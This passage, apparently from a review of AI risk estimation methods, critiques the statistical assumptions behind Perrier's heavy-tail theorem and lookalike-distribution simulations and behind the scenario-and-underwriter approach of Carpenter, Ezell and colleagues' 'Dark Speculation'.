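
where c is a constant. The result has a power-law tail if the margin does. If the chance of exceeding a margin z falls as z^(−a), then the chance of exceeding a loss y falls as y^(−a/k). But if the margin has an exponential tail, the mean loss is finite for every k. The heavy tail therefore comes mostly from an assumption about the margin, for which Perrier has no AI data.

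In Perrier's worked example, the system's state changes with the square root of the margin. If the loss is proportional to the state, k is ½ and the loss's tail exponent is 2a, so the loss has a thinner tail than the margin.

The theorem also contradicts itself, because it assumes that the margin needed for a loss of y shrinks to zero as y grows, while the formula above makes that margin grow. A shrinking margin would make sense only if the loss were largest just above the critical value and smaller further beyond it. Losses would then have a power-law tail even if the margin had a thin tail. But it is hard to see why an AI system that barely crosses a danger threshold would do more damage than one that goes far past it.

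### Borrowed distributions with an added tail

Perrier proposes a more practical method in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025). When there are no data on an AI system, the analyst starts with a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process, such as the time that non-AI robots take to pick items in a warehouse. To allow for rare and severe failures, the analyst draws from a generalized Pareto distribution instead with a small probability ε. Experts choose ε and the shape of the added tail, and revise them as data arrive.

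The mixture formula is ordinary probability theory, so what is distinctive about the result comes from the borrowed distribution and the experts' choices. If the borrowed distribution is the log-normal for 2 to 200 attempts, ε is 2%, and the generalized Pareto has a scale of 1,000 attempts, the overall mean depends on the shape parameter ξ. A higher ξ gives a heavier tail. The mean is 92 attempts when ξ is 0.5, 252 when it is 0.9, and infinite when it is 1 or above. The cyber study with the hybrid fit implies a ξ of about 0.8, which would give a mean of about 155. That value of ξ is at least a measured starting point, if AI failures resemble the cyber losses in the study's data.

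Perrier demonstrates the method on an invented delivery business that uses AI for forecasting, picking and delivery. In one simulation, replacing all three steps with AI lowers the average total cost or time from 13.0 to 11.8 units, but raises the average over the worst 5% of cases from 50 to 63. This shows that a better average can hide a worse tail. Perrier put the rare failures into the model, so the result isn't evidence that AI has this effect.

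The simulation also shows that a distribution's name is a poor guide to its tail. Perrier represents extreme forecasting errors with a log-normal distribution that has a mean of 3.7 and a 99th percentile of 17.5. These errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones, which come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and a 99th percentile of 23.

### Separating frequency from severity

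In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about catastrophes nobody has thought of than about the shape of the tail. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. They base this approach on an exercise in which the U.S. government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium in Atlanta.

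If catastrophes arrive at random, each with its own loss, the expected annual loss is the expected number of events per year times the mean loss per event, summed over all types of catastrophe. This holds for any loss distribution with a finite mean, so the analyst doesn't need to assume a log-normal. But the mean is the hardest thing to learn about a heavy-tailed loss, and the underwriters have to supply it from judgment.

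Carpenter and colleagues derive how much an analyst underestimates the total by ignoring imagined events. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and would kill a million people, while another has a 1 in 100 chance and would kill 20,000. Together they add 1,200 expected deaths a year. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios and has a 25% chance of allowing for each one misses 900 of those deaths on average.

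The derivation assumes that the underwriters' figures are right on average, so it mostly shows that leaving positive numbers out of a sum makes the sum smaller. The scenarios also mustn't overlap, or the analyst will count some deaths twice. A very detailed scenario will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so the underwriters have to estimate the frequency of a whole class of similar events and agree on where that class ends.

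Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that they average zero, so the errors make the total less certain without biasing it. But errors in estimates that span orders of magnitude are more likely to be multiplicative. If underwriters are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, their estimates average about five times the true loss, and adding more scenarios doesn't remove the bias.
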